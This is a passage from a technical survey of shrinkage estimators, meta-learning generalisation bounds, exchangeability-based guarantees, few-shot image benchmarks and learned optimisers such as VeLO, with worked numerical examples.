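Under a normal prior, shrinkage moves each observation toward the centre in proportion to its distance from the centre, so the observations that fit the prior worst move the most. In 1971 Efron and Morris proposed limited translation estimators, which cap this movement. These use the pooled estimate for a task unless it is more than a fixed distance from the task's own observation, in which case they move the observation toward the centre by only that fixed distance.

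For the baseball data, a cap of 0.68 noise standard deviations gives Clemente an estimate of .351, close to the .346 he achieved. Efron and Morris calculated that this cap cuts the largest expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80 percent of the expected savings from pooling. On the actual results, the total squared error rose from 5.01 with full pooling to about 5.8. A looser cap lowered the total to about 4.5 and gave Clemente an estimate of .334. Under the 0.68 cap, Munson's error grew from 1.08 to 1.49 noise standard deviations, because the cap also limited a correction that his estimate needed.

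Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, calculated the trade-off for tasks from N(0, 1) with one observation each. If k is the largest pull allowed, the worst expected error for any θ is 1 + k². Their results, with the caps worked out from that formula, are:

| Largest pull allowed | Average error | Worst expected error for any task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
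| 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 2.02 |
| no cap | 0.50 | unlimited |

A cap of 0.8 reduces the expected error for the task at θ = 5 from 6.5 to about 1.7 and raises the average error by a tenth. That looks like a good trade, but someone still has to choose the cap, and Koenker and Gu call this kind of choice "a delicate issue".

They also explain what sort of belief would justify a cap. In 1952 Hodges and Lehmann showed that limiting the worst error is equivalent to preparing for a task distribution in which a small share of tasks could come from anywhere. The cap of 0.8 is close to the best rule for someone who trusts N(0, 1) for 90 percent of tasks and wants protection against the worst possible source for the other 10 percent. (Some later meta-learners train for the worst case in a similar spirit.)

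### Letting a task leave the pool

A cap still moves a very distant task by the full amount allowed. A prior with heavy tails, meaning one that gives far-off values more probability than a normal distribution does, can release such a task almost completely. The reason is visible in a formula that Koenker and Gu use throughout, which holds for normal noise with variance 1:

estimate = x + f′(x)/f(x),

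where f is the density of observations across all tasks. The pull is the slope of log f. If f is normal, the slope gets steeper in proportion to x. If f has exponential tails, the slope levels off, which amounts to a cap. If the prior is a Cauchy distribution, whose density falls off like 1/x², the slope is roughly −2/x and the pull dies away. With a standard Cauchy prior, an observation of 5 gives an estimate of about 4.6 and an observation of 10 gives about 9.8, where the N(0, 1) prior gives 2.5 and 5.

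A mixture of two priors has a similar effect and is easier to interpret. Suppose that a task belongs to the N(0, 1) pool with probability 0.9 and otherwise has a mean drawn from N(0, 100), a nearly uninformative prior. After an observation of 1, the probability that the task belongs to the pool is 98 percent, and the estimate is 0.51. After an observation of 5, the probability is 12 percent and the estimate is 4.65. If every task comes from the pool, using the mixture raises the average error only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

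The protection is weakest for tasks at a moderate distance. By numerical integration, the expected error is about 2.2 for θ = 3, 2.7 for θ = 4 and 2.3 for θ = 5, and it falls to 1.0 for θ = 10. A task at θ = 10 is clearly an outlier, but a task at θ = 4 often produces an observation of 3, which could also come from an ordinary task with a lot of noise, so the model shrinks the estimate nearly halfway back to the group mean.

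An extreme observation may also be a bad measurement of an ordinary task. Koenker and Gu show that allowing for heavy-tailed noise makes the best rule shrink extreme observations more, whereas heavy-tailed priors make it shrink them less. In one of their simulations, task means lay between 0 and 3, and one noise term in five came from a distribution three times as wide as the rest. A method that assumed normal noise had an average error of 1.00, and a version that allowed for heavier-tailed noise had 0.61. With only one observation per task, analysts must choose between the two treatments based on what they believe about the measurements. Ten observations from the same task, all near 5, would largely settle the question in favor of an unusual task.

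Clinical statisticians later used mixtures of this kind in basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases at once, often cancers in different organs with the same mutation. Each disease, or "basket", may have only a handful of patients, which is a strong reason to pool data across baskets. But the drug may work in one organ and fail in another. An exchangeable/non-exchangeable model gives each basket some probability of sharing a common distribution of response rates and some probability of having a separate prior. The patients' results then update those probabilities for each basket.

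For instance, suppose that the data from the other baskets support a common distribution of response rates with a mean of 20 percent (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8), and that a basket not exchangeable with them could have any rate from 0 to 100 percent with equal probability. In a new basket, 7 of 10 patients respond. Full pooling estimates its response rate at 45 percent. A mixture model that gives exchangeability a prior probability of 50 percent lowers that probability to about 10 percent and estimates the response rate at 64 percent.

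With so few patients, the estimate depends heavily on the starting probability that the basket is exchangeable. If that probability is 90 percent, the estimate drops to 56 percent. With 14 responses among 20 patients, the two starting probabilities give estimates of 67 and 63 percent. A trial with five or six baskets gives little basis for choosing between them, because those baskets are the only evidence of how often one differs from the rest.

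## Guarantees for new tasks from the same distribution, 1995 to 2022

A meta-learner may train on thousands of tasks, compared with five or six diseases in a basket trial, and can learn a good deal about the task distribution from them. From the 1990s, learning theorists tried to work out how much. They wanted the kind of guarantee that already existed for single tasks, where good results on enough training examples make good results on new examples very likely. For a meta-learner, the guarantee would cover new tasks instead of new examples.

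### Baxter's model of inductive bias learning

*Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1995) gave an early theorem of this kind, and *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) contains the full theory. Baxter started from the problem of choosing a hypothesis space, the set of candidate rules from which a learning system picks one. If the space is too small, it may contain no good rule, however much data the system has, but if it is too large, the system can't tell from a few examples which rule is good. Experts usually choose the space by hand, and their choice is the system's inductive bias. Baxter wanted the system to choose the space itself, using evidence from many tasks.

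His example also uses handwriting, but his tasks are characters rather than writers. One task is to tell A from everything else, another is to do the same for B, and so on. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts helps with all of them, so a system trained on enough characters could learn to use that step for the next one.

In the formal model, the system receives a family of hypothesis spaces, n tasks from the task distribution and m examples of each task. The training error of a space H is the error of its best-fitting rule on each training task, averaged over the n tasks. Its true error is the average, over all tasks that the distribution can produce, of the error of the best rule in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every space in the family satisfies

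true error of H ≤ training error of H + ε,

provided that

n ≥ (256/ε²) × ln(8C₁/δ) and m ≥ (256/(nε²)) × ln(8C₂/δ),

and that n and m are both at least 64/ε². The quantities C₁ and C₂ measure how rich the family is. C₁ is the number of representatives needed for every space to have nearly the same errors as one of them. C₂ is the corresponding number for choices of one space together with n rules from it, one per task.

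The theorem has separate conditions for the number of tasks and the number of examples because there can be enough of one and too few of the other. A million letters from one writer reveal very little about other writers. Adding writers doesn't help if there is only one letter from each, because a single letter doesn't show how its writer writes.

For a family of 1,000 spaces, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the theorem requires about 307,000 tasks and at least 6,400 examples of each. These numbers are far too large to guide practice, but the theorem is interesting because it shows how the requirements grow.

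Baxter's best-known result concerns neural networks that share a set of learned features across tasks. Let a be the number of examples that a task needs when the right features are already known, and let b measure the complexity of the possible feature sets. With n tasks, each one then needs a number of examples proportional to

a + b/n.

Ignoring constants, if a is 100 and b is 10,000, a system that learns a single task needs 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 200 examples per task, and with 1,000 tasks it needs 110. The b examples needed to learn the features are divided among the tasks, but each task still needs its own a examples. Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for features that take only two values, so the pattern is not an artefact of the proof.

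This saving applies to the training tasks. For the features to work on new tasks, the number of training tasks must also grow in proportion to b. Baxter reports an experiment with Peter Bartlett in which they trained a measure of distance between images on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

Baxter's true error can be lower than the error a user would see. His theorem guarantees that the chosen space contains a good rule for most new tasks, but a system with five examples of a new task may not find that rule. A separate theorem of Baxter's covers learning within a fixed space, and it requires enough examples of the new task.

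### Maurer's stability bound

Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, bounded the error that a system makes on a new task after adapting to m examples. Instead of measuring the richness of a family, he measured how much the system depends on any one piece of data. Suppose that deleting one training task never changes the average loss on a task's adaptation examples by more than β′. Suppose also that deleting one adaptation example never changes the adapted model's loss on any data point by more than β. If losses lie between 0 and M, then for every task distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

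R ≤ R̂ + 2β′ + (4nβ′ + M) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + 2β.

The terms have the following meanings:

- R is the expected loss on a new task. Someone draws a task, draws m examples of it, lets the system adapt to them and tests it on a fresh example.
- R̂ is the average loss on the n training tasks, measured on the same examples that the system adapted to.
- 2β′ allows for the influence that each training task had on the system whose loss we measure on it.
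- The square-root term allows for luck in which n tasks turned up.
- 2β allows for testing the adapted model on its own adaptation examples.

Suppose M is 1, δ is 0.05, β′ is 1/n and β is 1/m. With 1,000 tasks and 50 examples per task, the three corrections are 0.002, 0.194 and 0.04, so R exceeds R̂ by at most 0.236. With 10,000 tasks, this maximum difference falls to 0.101. With only five examples per task, the last correction alone is 0.4, regardless of the number of tasks.

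The last correction is necessary because a system can fit its adaptation examples perfectly without learning anything useful. Maurer's example is a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each item the label of the most similar stored example. It makes no errors on the stored examples because each is most similar to itself.

Modern meta-learners avoid this problem by measuring their training loss on query examples. Chen, Wu and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020) that this removes the term 2β. For 10,000 tasks with five adaptation examples each, the gap shrinks from 0.461 to 0.061. Five examples may still be too few to learn a task, but the measured training loss will then be high.

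If the system only has to choose among K ready-made learning procedures, Maurer's method gives a much simpler correction, √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)). He assumes each procedure's loss is measured on examples it did not adapt to. For 1,000 procedures, about 500 tasks are enough to reduce the correction to 0.1, compared with the 307,000 that Baxter's theorem requires for 1,000 hypothesis spaces.

For deep networks, the difficulty is showing that β′ is small. Chen, Wu and colleagues derive a β′ of order 1/n for systems that update on one task at a time, but they assume that the loss is smooth and changes at a limited rate. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (Chen, Shui and Marchand, 2021) points out that the constant limiting this rate can be extremely large even for simple networks. The bound is then vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

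### Paying for distance from a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to systems that learn a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. The bound grows with the KL divergence between this distribution and a prior chosen before seeing the data. It is tight when the prior already favours good rules, and other tasks are a natural source for such a prior.

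Pentina and Lampert turned this idea into a meta-learning bound in 2014. Their meta-learner learns a distribution over priors. The bound includes one term for how far that distribution diverges from its starting point, and further terms for how far each task's distribution over rules diverges from the learned prior. Amit and Meir tightened the bound in 2018. According to Chen, Shui and Marchand, one weakness of the earlier version is that the divergence is outside the square root. With 10,000 tasks and a divergence of 100, the term for the shared prior is roughly √(100/10,000) = 0.1 if the divergence is inside the root and 100/√10,000 = 1 if it is outside.

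The penalty for each task works much like shrinkage. If the prior is N(0, 1) and a task's learned distribution is N(θ, 1), the divergence is θ²/2, and the penalty for m examples is about √(θ²/(4m)), ignoring logarithmic terms. With ten examples, the penalty is 0.16 for a task at θ = 1 and 0.79 for an outlying task at θ = 5. With 1,000 examples, the outlying task's penalty falls to 0.08. The meta-learning bound covers an average over tasks, so a few large penalties hardly affect it.

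Farid and Majumdar (2021) criticize earlier bounds as either difficult to evaluate or vacuous in fairly simple settings. Their paper, *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, combines a stability argument for learning within a task with a PAC-Bayes argument for learning across tasks.

### How much one task's examples say about the others

Information-theoretic bounds measure how much the trained system reveals about its training data. If it would have come out nearly the same with different data, it can't have fitted the accidents of the data it saw. Chen, Shui and Marchand use mutual information, written I, which is zero for two independent quantities and grows as one reveals more about the other. Let U be the parameters that all tasks share, Wᵢ the parameters specific to task i, Sᵢ that task's m examples and S all the training data. They state that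 the expected gap between the loss on new tasks and the training loss is at most

√( (2σ²/(nm)) × [ I(U; S) + Σᵢ I(Wᵢ; Sᵢ | U) ] ),

where σ describes how widely losses vary and is 1/2 for losses between 0 and 1. The first information term covers what the system learned about the task distribution. The second covers what it learned about each task beyond what the shared parameters already contain.

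As printed, this bound can't hold for every task distribution. The mint that makes two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers is a counterexample. A meta-learner trains on one coin, flipped 100 times, and predicts that every future coin will always land the way this one did. Its training error is 0 and its expected error on a new coin is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. It has learned only which of two equally likely coins it saw, or 0.69 nats of information, so the formula limits the gap to √(0.5/100 × 0.69), or about 0.06.

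The formula treats 100 flips of one coin as 100 independent pieces of evidence about the mint. The flips are exchangeable but not independent, and the 99 after the first add no information about the mint. If we divide the information about shared parameters by the number of tasks alone, the limit becomes 0.59, which is consistent with the true gap of 0.5.

Under extra conditions, all the examples from all the tasks can count towards learning what the tasks share. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning*, compare two rates for systems that learn a shared representation and then fit a simple rule to each task on top of it. Let C_H be the complexity of the possible representations and C_F that of the task-specific rules. An older bound shrinks like √(C_H/n) + √(C_F/m), and a newer one like

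√( C_H/(nm) + C_F/m ).

With C_H = 10,000, C_F = 10, n = 1,000 tasks and m = 100 examples per task, the older expression is about 3.5 and the newer one about 0.45, ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting the newer expression equal to ε and solving for m gives m = (C_F + C_H/n)/ε², which has the same form as Baxter's a + b/n.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin proved the faster rate in 2020 for training tasks that are diverse enough, meaning that together they depend on every part of the representation a new task might need. A single trick coin does not meet this condition, no matter how many times it is flipped. Hellström and Durisi derived the same rate from information measures, under certain assumptions about the representations and rules.

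### Swapping the held-out task with a training task

All of these bounds assume that tasks are drawn i.i.d. from one unknown distribution, as do later ones, such as the stability bounds in Wang and Arora's *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning* (2024). But some useful guarantees require only that tasks be exchangeable.

Given n + 1 exchangeable tasks, we can leave out each task in turn, train on the other n and record the error on the one left out. This gives n + 1 scores. If the training procedure ignores the order of its tasks, or shuffles them first, the scores are also exchangeable, because reordering the tasks only reorders the scores. The held-out task's expected error therefore equals the expected average of all the leave-one-out errors, as in the earlier proof about private learning. Maurer uses the same step within a task, where the leave-one-out error on m examples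 has the same expectation as the error on a new example after training on m − 1.

The symmetry also gives a test for outlying tasks. Each of the n + 1 tasks is equally likely to score strictly worse than all the others, so the held-out task does so with probability 1/(n + 1) if ties are impossible, and at most 1/(n + 1) otherwise.

Computing every leave-one-out score requires training the system n + 1 times. A faster version trains it once and compares the new task with tasks not used in training. FEMNIST has 538 test writers. If a new writer is exchangeable with them, the probability that the recogniser does worse on the new writer than on any of the 538 is at most 1/539, or about 0.2 percent. Such a result would therefore be good evidence that the new writer comes from a different distribution. With only ten comparison writers, the bound would be 1/11, so even the worst score would be weak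 evidence.

The test can't distinguish between a rare draw and a draw from another population. Of 1,000 new writers from the original population, about two should score worse than all 538 test writers. The test also misses tasks that are unusual in ways that don't affect the score. It needs labelled query examples from the new writer, unless the score uses only the adaptation examples, for instance by leaving out one at a time.

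Aliakbarpour and colleagues' theorem on private learning is a clean use of the swap. It shows that a private multitask learner, which only has to do well on the tasks it trained on, also works as a meta-learner, even if the tasks are not independent. Its error on the new task is at most e^ε·α + δ. Because the learner is private, one trained system can replace n + 1 retrained ones.

Privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. In one problem that Aliakbarpour and colleagues analyse, each of n people has a list of d entries, each 1 or −1, and all the lists come from the same distribution. Each person wants to estimate the average value of one particular entry. Without privacy, the squared error is about 1/n. A private system that publishes one summary for everyone has an error of about d/(ε²n²) + 1/n. If d is 10,000 and n is 1,000, that is roughly 0.01 for ε = 1, ten times the non-private error. At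 ε = 0.1, which would make the factor e^ε close to 1, the same accuracy requires about 10,000 people. They also prove a lower bound that matches the privacy term up to constants and logarithms, so a better algorithm could not avoid this loss of accuracy.

### Testing a fixed meta-learner on fresh tasks

The swap gives the expected error over all possible outcomes, including which tasks are drawn, but a user wants to know the average error for the tasks at hand. Suppose a collection of tasks is equally likely to be all easy, with an error of 0 on each, or all hard, with an error of 0.4 on each. The tasks are exchangeable and the expected error is 0.2, but the average error a user sees will be either 0 or 0.4.

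That requires concentration, the tendency of an observed average to lie close to the true one. Exchangeability doesn't provide it directly, but de Finetti's theorem does for an unlimited supply of tasks, because they are i.i.d. once we fix the hidden task distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then applies. If N independent losses lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls more than ε below the true mean is at most exp(−2Nε²). Setting this to 5 percent gives

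ε = √(ln 20/(2N)).

For a fixed meta-learner tested on 100 fresh tasks, ε is 0.12, and for 1,000 tasks it is 0.04. If the observed average error is 5 percent, the average error under the hidden distribution is at most 17 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second, with 95 percent confidence. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the true average is whichever of 0 and 0.4 applies to this collection. (Hoeffding also proved the inequality for draws without replacement, so it covers a shuffled finite list, where the true mean is the average over the whole list.)

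The meta-learner has to be fixed before the test. If an engineer tries ten versions on the same 100 tasks and keeps the best, Maurer's correction for choosing among K procedures, with K = 10, increases the gap from 0.12 to 0.16.

N is the number of tasks, not images. For the 538 FEMNIST test writers, ε is about 0.053, so an observed error of 5.3 percent supports an upper limit of about 10.6 percent for one recogniser chosen in advance. Images by the same writer share that writer's habits, so extra images from one writer provide little information about other writers. If each writer supplied 60 query images, using all 32,280 images as N would wrongly reduce ε to 0.007.

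### An average over tasks is not a promise about each task

Maurer notes that learning about the task distribution can make a meta-learner better than other systems only on average over that distribution. As in the example of the shaky writers, a meta-learner with an average error of 5 percent can still fail completely on 5 percent of the tasks.

Baxter acknowledged that his theorem does not exclude "really bad performance on some tasks", and he limited how common such tasks can be with Markov's inequality. For any threshold γ,

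share of tasks with error of at least γ ≤ average error/γ.

With an average error of 5 percent, at most 10 percent of tasks can have an error of 50 percent or more.

Counting failures directly gives a better limit. A task counts as a failure if the error on it is at least 50 percent. If a fixed meta-learner has no failures on 1,000 fresh tasks, then with 95 percent confidence, at most 0.3 percent of tasks in the distribution are failures. For 538 tasks without a failure, the limit is 0.56 percent. The recogniser could still fail on every writer with a style that occurs once in 1,000 writers, because 0.1 percent is below both limits.

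To check one kind of task, an analyst needs fresh tasks of that kind. Getting a gap of 0.12 for shaky writers requires 100 of them. If one writer in 100 is shaky, the analyst must collect about 10,000 writers to find that many. The analyst also has to suspect in advance that shakiness matters.

The most dependable evidence about a single task is its own labelled data. Maurer contrasts his bound, which applies before anyone has seen data from the new task, with ordinary learning bounds, which apply afterwards and hold for every task. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to a single task. If a writer labels 100 query images chosen at random from their own writing, then with 95 percent confidence the adapted recogniser's true error on that writer's letters is at most 0.12 above the observed error, whichever population the writer comes from. With only five images, that margin grows to 0.55.

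*Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data* asks whether data from other sources could tighten the bound for a particular source, and leaves the question open. A positive answer would be valuable, because a hundred labelled images is a lot to ask of each new user. But any such improvement requires an assumption about how that source relates to the others, and five labelled images are too few to check it.

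## Few-shot classifiers and learned optimisers, 2016 to 2026: test tasks of a different kind

Meta-learning researchers seldom test their systems under the conditions that the bounds for i.i.d. tasks assume. Since 2016 the standard test has used photographs of kinds of objects that never appeared in training. More ambitious projects have tested learned training procedures on networks or games very different from those used in training. Some of these systems still did well, which raises the question of what each one's training and test tasks had in common.

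### How a few-shot benchmark builds its tasks

A few-shot image benchmark takes a collection of labelled photographs and divides the classes, rather than the photographs, into three groups. *mini*ImageNet, from 2016, has 100 classes from the much larger ImageNet collection: 64 for training, 16 for validation (choosing between versions of a system) and 20 for testing. To make a task, the experimenter picks five classes from one group, numbers them 1 to 5, and draws a few photographs of each as adaptation examples and more as query examples. Training tasks can include jellyfish and barrels, but lions and school buses appear only in test tasks.

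Setlur and colleagues compared four methods on such tasks. Three use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. One of these, the prototypical network, averages the lists for each class's adaptation examples and gives a query the label of the nearest average. The other two fit a simple classifier to the lists. One uses a support vector machine (SVM), which maximises the gap between classes, and the other uses ridge regression. The fourth, first-order MAML, learns starting weights for a whole network and adapts them with a few steps of ordinary training.

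Many researchers had treated these benchmarks as in-distribution tests, because some of them split their classes at random. Setlur and colleagues argue by elimination that this is a mistake. They consider the case where training and test tasks come from one distribution over five-class tasks, every class is equally likely, and training uses 1,000 tasks, or 5,000 picks of a class. If the distribution covered 100 classes, the chance that a given class appeared in none of the training tasks would be about 5 in 10²³, so the test tasks would contain no classes absent from training. If it covered 100,000 classes, the training tasks would include more than 4,800 of them, but *mini*ImageNet has only 64 training classes. No number of classes between 100 and 100,000 fits the benchmarks either.

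### Rankings that reverse

For a true in-distribution test, the split has to shuffle tasks. Setlur and colleagues did this with the FEMNIST writers, and with Zappos, the shoe photographs in which a task is a pair of attributes. They also made a second version of Zappos in which the test tasks use attributes that no training task had. The percentages of query examples labelled correctly were:

| Method | FEMNIST | Zappos, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 50 training tasks | Zappos, new attributes | *mini*ImageNet |
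|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 94.72 | 86.58 | 77.67 | 74.67 | 76.22 |
| Ridge regression | 94.71 | 85.56 | 74.75 | 73.50 | 77.20 |
| SVM | 94.22 | 85.12 | 74.06 | 72.84 | 77.72 |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.14 | 69.85 | 68.12 | 75.96 |

(First-order MAML can't run on FEMNIST as it stands, because the number of characters varies between writers.)

The prototypical network leads the SVM by half a percentage point on FEMNIST, but the confidence intervals overlap. On Zappos it leads by 1.5 points with 1,000 training tasks and by 3.6 points with 50. On *mini*ImageNet the SVM leads by 1.5 points, a margin as large as the gains claimed for many new methods over their predecessors.

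The datasets differ in many ways besides how they were split, so Setlur and colleagues also ran both tests within each of four image benchmarks. They tested each system on the usual new classes and on unseen photographs of the training classes. On the training classes, the four methods ranked in the same order as on FEMNIST and Zappos. Two simpler systems, which were first trained on ordinary image classification instead of few-shot tasks, beat all four methods on new classes but did not beat the best of them on the training classes.

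Two popular training tricks also raised accuracy on new classes and lowered it on familiar ones. One always uses the same photographs of a class as its adaptation examples, and the other trains on tasks with more than five classes. Setlur and colleagues conclude that an algorithm with these results has in some sense failed to learn what the training tasks had in common.

That conclusion seems too strong, because remembering particular classes also helps on an in-distribution test. Every FEMNIST writer writes the same alphabet, so a recogniser can learn a lot about the letter A before it is given a new writer's version. Such knowledge helps much less when the test classes are new, as when a model trained on jellyfish has to tell lions from school buses. A method that stores less about its training classes and more about images in general would score lower on the in-distribution test but higher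 on new classes. Its lower score would not mean it had failed to learn anything that new classes require.

The table also shows that a change of distribution alone doesn't necessarily reverse the ranking of the methods. On Zappos, accuracy is about 12 points lower with new attributes than with familiar ones, but the methods keep their order. Test tasks are called "out-of-distribution" whichever way they differ from the training tasks, so the best method for one such test may not be the best for another.

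### Are the classes exchangeable, or the tasks?

The *mini*ImageNet split shuffled classes, which makes the classes exchangeable but not the tasks. Two random five-class tasks drawn from the 64 training classes share at least one class about 34 percent of the time, but a training task and a test task never do. If one test task were mixed in with 1,000 training tasks, anyone could identify it as the only task that shares no class with the others. The proof that swaps a held-out task with a training task therefore fails here.

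The same proof works if we swap classes. Suppose a system trains on 64 classes from the shuffled list and faces a test task made from five others. Its expected accuracy is the same as if we had drawn any five of those 69 classes for the test and trained on the remaining 64. So a random split of classes does support an in-distribution claim, about new classes from the same source. Setlur and colleagues use this fact themselves when they note that accuracy on a random set of test classes equals, on average, accuracy on the larger collection it came from. They are right that the tasks come from two different distributions once the split is fixed. But someone who wants to know how a system will do on another ImageNet class can still learn it from *mini*ImageNet. (This doesn't hold for *tiered*ImageNet or FC-100, two benchmarks that did not split their classes at random.)

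Drawing every training task from the same 64 classes limits the amount of evidence. Those classes can form 9.1 × 10⁸ five-class tasks, but they provide only 64 examples of what a class can be like, and only 12 of the tasks can be formed without sharing a class. With 12 tasks, Maurer's correction for choosing the best of ten learning procedures at 95 percent confidence is 0.47, which is too large to be useful. Wrongly counting all the possible tasks as independent would give a correction of 0.00005.

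The 20 test classes have the same problem, since they yield only four tasks without a shared class. A version of Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages over overlapping tasks, but its N is the largest number of tasks that share no classes. With N = 4, the margin is 0.61. The *mini*ImageNet accuracies have confidence intervals of about ±0.15 points, but these only account for chance in which tasks are drawn from the same 20 classes, not in which 20 classes the benchmark has.

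Setlur and colleagues measured how much this second kind of luck matters. They compared a prototypical network and a ridge-regression system, whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 unused ImageNet classes, on 100 random sets of 20 of those classes. The worse system came out ahead on 15 sets, and on another 25 the better system's lead was more than twice its true size. When the sets were drawn from 552 classes and the true difference was a full point, the worse system still came out ahead 10 percent of the time. By comparison, when two ordinary image classifiers half a point apart were tested on random subsets of test photographs, the worse one came out ahead 3 percent of the time.

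With 160 test classes instead of 20, the worse system never came out ahead in 100 trials. Training on 351 classes instead of 64 roughly halved how often the systems were ranked in the wrong order. The SVM's 1.5-point lead on *mini*ImageNet was measured on one fixed set of 20 test classes, so it is weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests.

### Choosing which version to test

A training run saves many versions of a system, and researchers usually pick the one that does best on the validation classes, which are different from the test classes. For a prototypical network on *mini*ImageNet, Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy on the test classes began to fall after the 30th pass through the training data, while accuracy on the validation classes held steady or kept rising. Among the versions saved after that point, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy was slightly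 negative, at about −0.12.

On FC-100, the versions chosen by validation accuracy scored 0.7 to 1.2 points below the best saved versions. The best versions of different methods often lie within 1.5 points of each other, so a poor choice of version can change which method appears best. Fresh photographs of the training classes were sometimes a better guide and sometimes a worse one. On *tiered*ImageNet, a prototypical network improved on training and test classes together, but on CIFAR-FS, the SVM system kept improving on its training classes while it got worse on new ones.

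The rankings agreed much better on the in-distribution version of Zappos. An engineer who expects outlying tasks has no such validation set unless she already has tasks of the kind she expects.

### Larger shifts

Other benchmarks soon made the test tasks less similar to the training tasks. Meta-Dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues introduced in 2020, combined ten image collections, including drawn characters, birds, fungi and aircraft, and kept two of them, traffic signs and everyday scenes, only for testing. In follow-up work the next year, they distinguished new classes from a collection used in training from classes in a collection not used in training. Setlur and colleagues point out that a method that did better on one of these kinds of classes could do worse on the other.

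Guo and colleagues went further with BSCD-FSL, also in 2020, by training systems on *mini*ImageNet and testing them on crop diseases, satellite pictures, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Every meta-learning method did worse than an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on the adaptation examples, and sometimes a meta-learner did worse than a network with random weights. Accuracy was lower on images that looked less like ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning may have helped because it changes more of the network using the new task's data.

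Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because few people still train an image system on 64 classes. Hu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, then trained as a prototypical network, labels about 98 percent of *mini*ImageNet's five-shot queries correctly. The benchmark had become easy largely because its test classes, such as lions and school buses, are ImageNet classes, so the pretraining had already included photographs of them. On the chest X-rays of BSCD-FSL, the same approach labelled fewer than 30 percent correctly with five adaptation examples per class, where guessing would get 20 percent. When a model has been trained on billions of images from the web, a list of held-out classes is little guide to what it has never seen, and the person running the test has to find that out separately.

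### Similarity or diversity

Training on tasks that are as varied as possible is a natural precaution when test tasks may be unusual. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, tested this with earthquake recordings. In each task, a model had to tell whether a five-second recording contained a seismic signal or only noise. Their simulator had five settings with three values each, which gave 243 tasks of 420 recordings each. They trained a separate network on each task, grouped the tasks by how similar the networks' internal representations were, and set aside one branch of 102 tasks for testing. A second test used 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

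Meta-training sampled tasks either uniformly or with equal weight for each branch of the family tree, so that rare kinds of task came up more often. The second method made the training tasks more diverse, in the sense of more spread out, without changing their number. It did worse on the simulated test tasks but better on the real recordings. In both cases, the better method gave more weight to training tasks that resembled the test tasks.

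Two comparisons are not much evidence for a general rule, and the similarity score has a flaw that Myren and colleagues acknowledge. The real recordings scored as moderately close to the simulated ones, but the networks adapted to the real ones more slowly than would be expected from that score. The score also can't be used to guide training in advance, because computing it for a test task requires a network trained on that task.

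Still, the result is consistent with how M, the largest ratio of test to training probability for any task, depends on the training distribution. Giving rare tasks more weight in training lowers M if the test tasks are of those kinds and raises it if they are not. An engineer who doesn't know what the outlying tasks will look like may reasonably spread out the training tasks as a precaution, but this worsens performance on the common tasks.

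Myren and colleagues also compared meta-learning with ordinary training followed by fine-tuning. Meta-learning adapted faster and more steadily when data were scarce or networks were small, but the gap closed as the data and networks grew. On the real recordings, networks trained from scratch on each task outperformed both approaches once training data were plentiful. Myren and colleagues suggest that more training leaves a model "dug-in", so that it needs more data to adapt to a distant task. A shrinkage estimator with a very narrow prior similarly needs more data to estimate a value far from the prior mean.

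### Learned optimisers

A meta-learner can also learn how to train other networks. Training a neural network means repeating one step many thousands of times. The computer works out the gradient, which tells how each weight affects the error, and an optimiser converts the gradient into a small change to each weight. Engineers usually use a hand-designed formula such as Adam for this conversion. In a learned optimiser, a small neural network does it instead:

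new weights = old weights − U(gradient, other measurements; θ).

Here θ stands for the optimiser's own weights, which meta-training adjusts. A task is a complete training run, with its own network, dataset and number of steps, and the score is the trained network's error.

The largest attempt so far is *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing over roughly four weeks. A TPU-month is a month of work by one of Google's AI chips. A program generated the training tasks by combining a type of network, a dataset, an error measure and settings such as depth and width. On 83 fairly small test tasks similar to the training ones, VeLO needed no tuning and was always faster than Adam with a tuned step size. It was more than four times faster on about half of them.

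VeLO also worked on several types of model that were absent from its training, including NeRF, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, and the image classifier MLP-Mixer. On both, it roughly matched a hand-designed optimiser tuned over 1,000 trials.

VeLO did poorly on large models and long training runs. On image models, it fell behind a carefully tuned Adam at about 300 million weights and further behind at 650 million. On a language model of 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser that used a quarter as much data per step. Metz and colleagues put the limit at around 500 million weights, and note that only a few of the training tasks had even 5 percent as many. To save computing time, they had drawn quick tasks more often than slow ones, which made large networks even rarer in training.

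VeLO's training runs lasted at most 20,000 steps at first and 200,000 after a later round of meta-training. One test trained the same network to predict the energies of crystals and varied only the length of the run. VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 or more, it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

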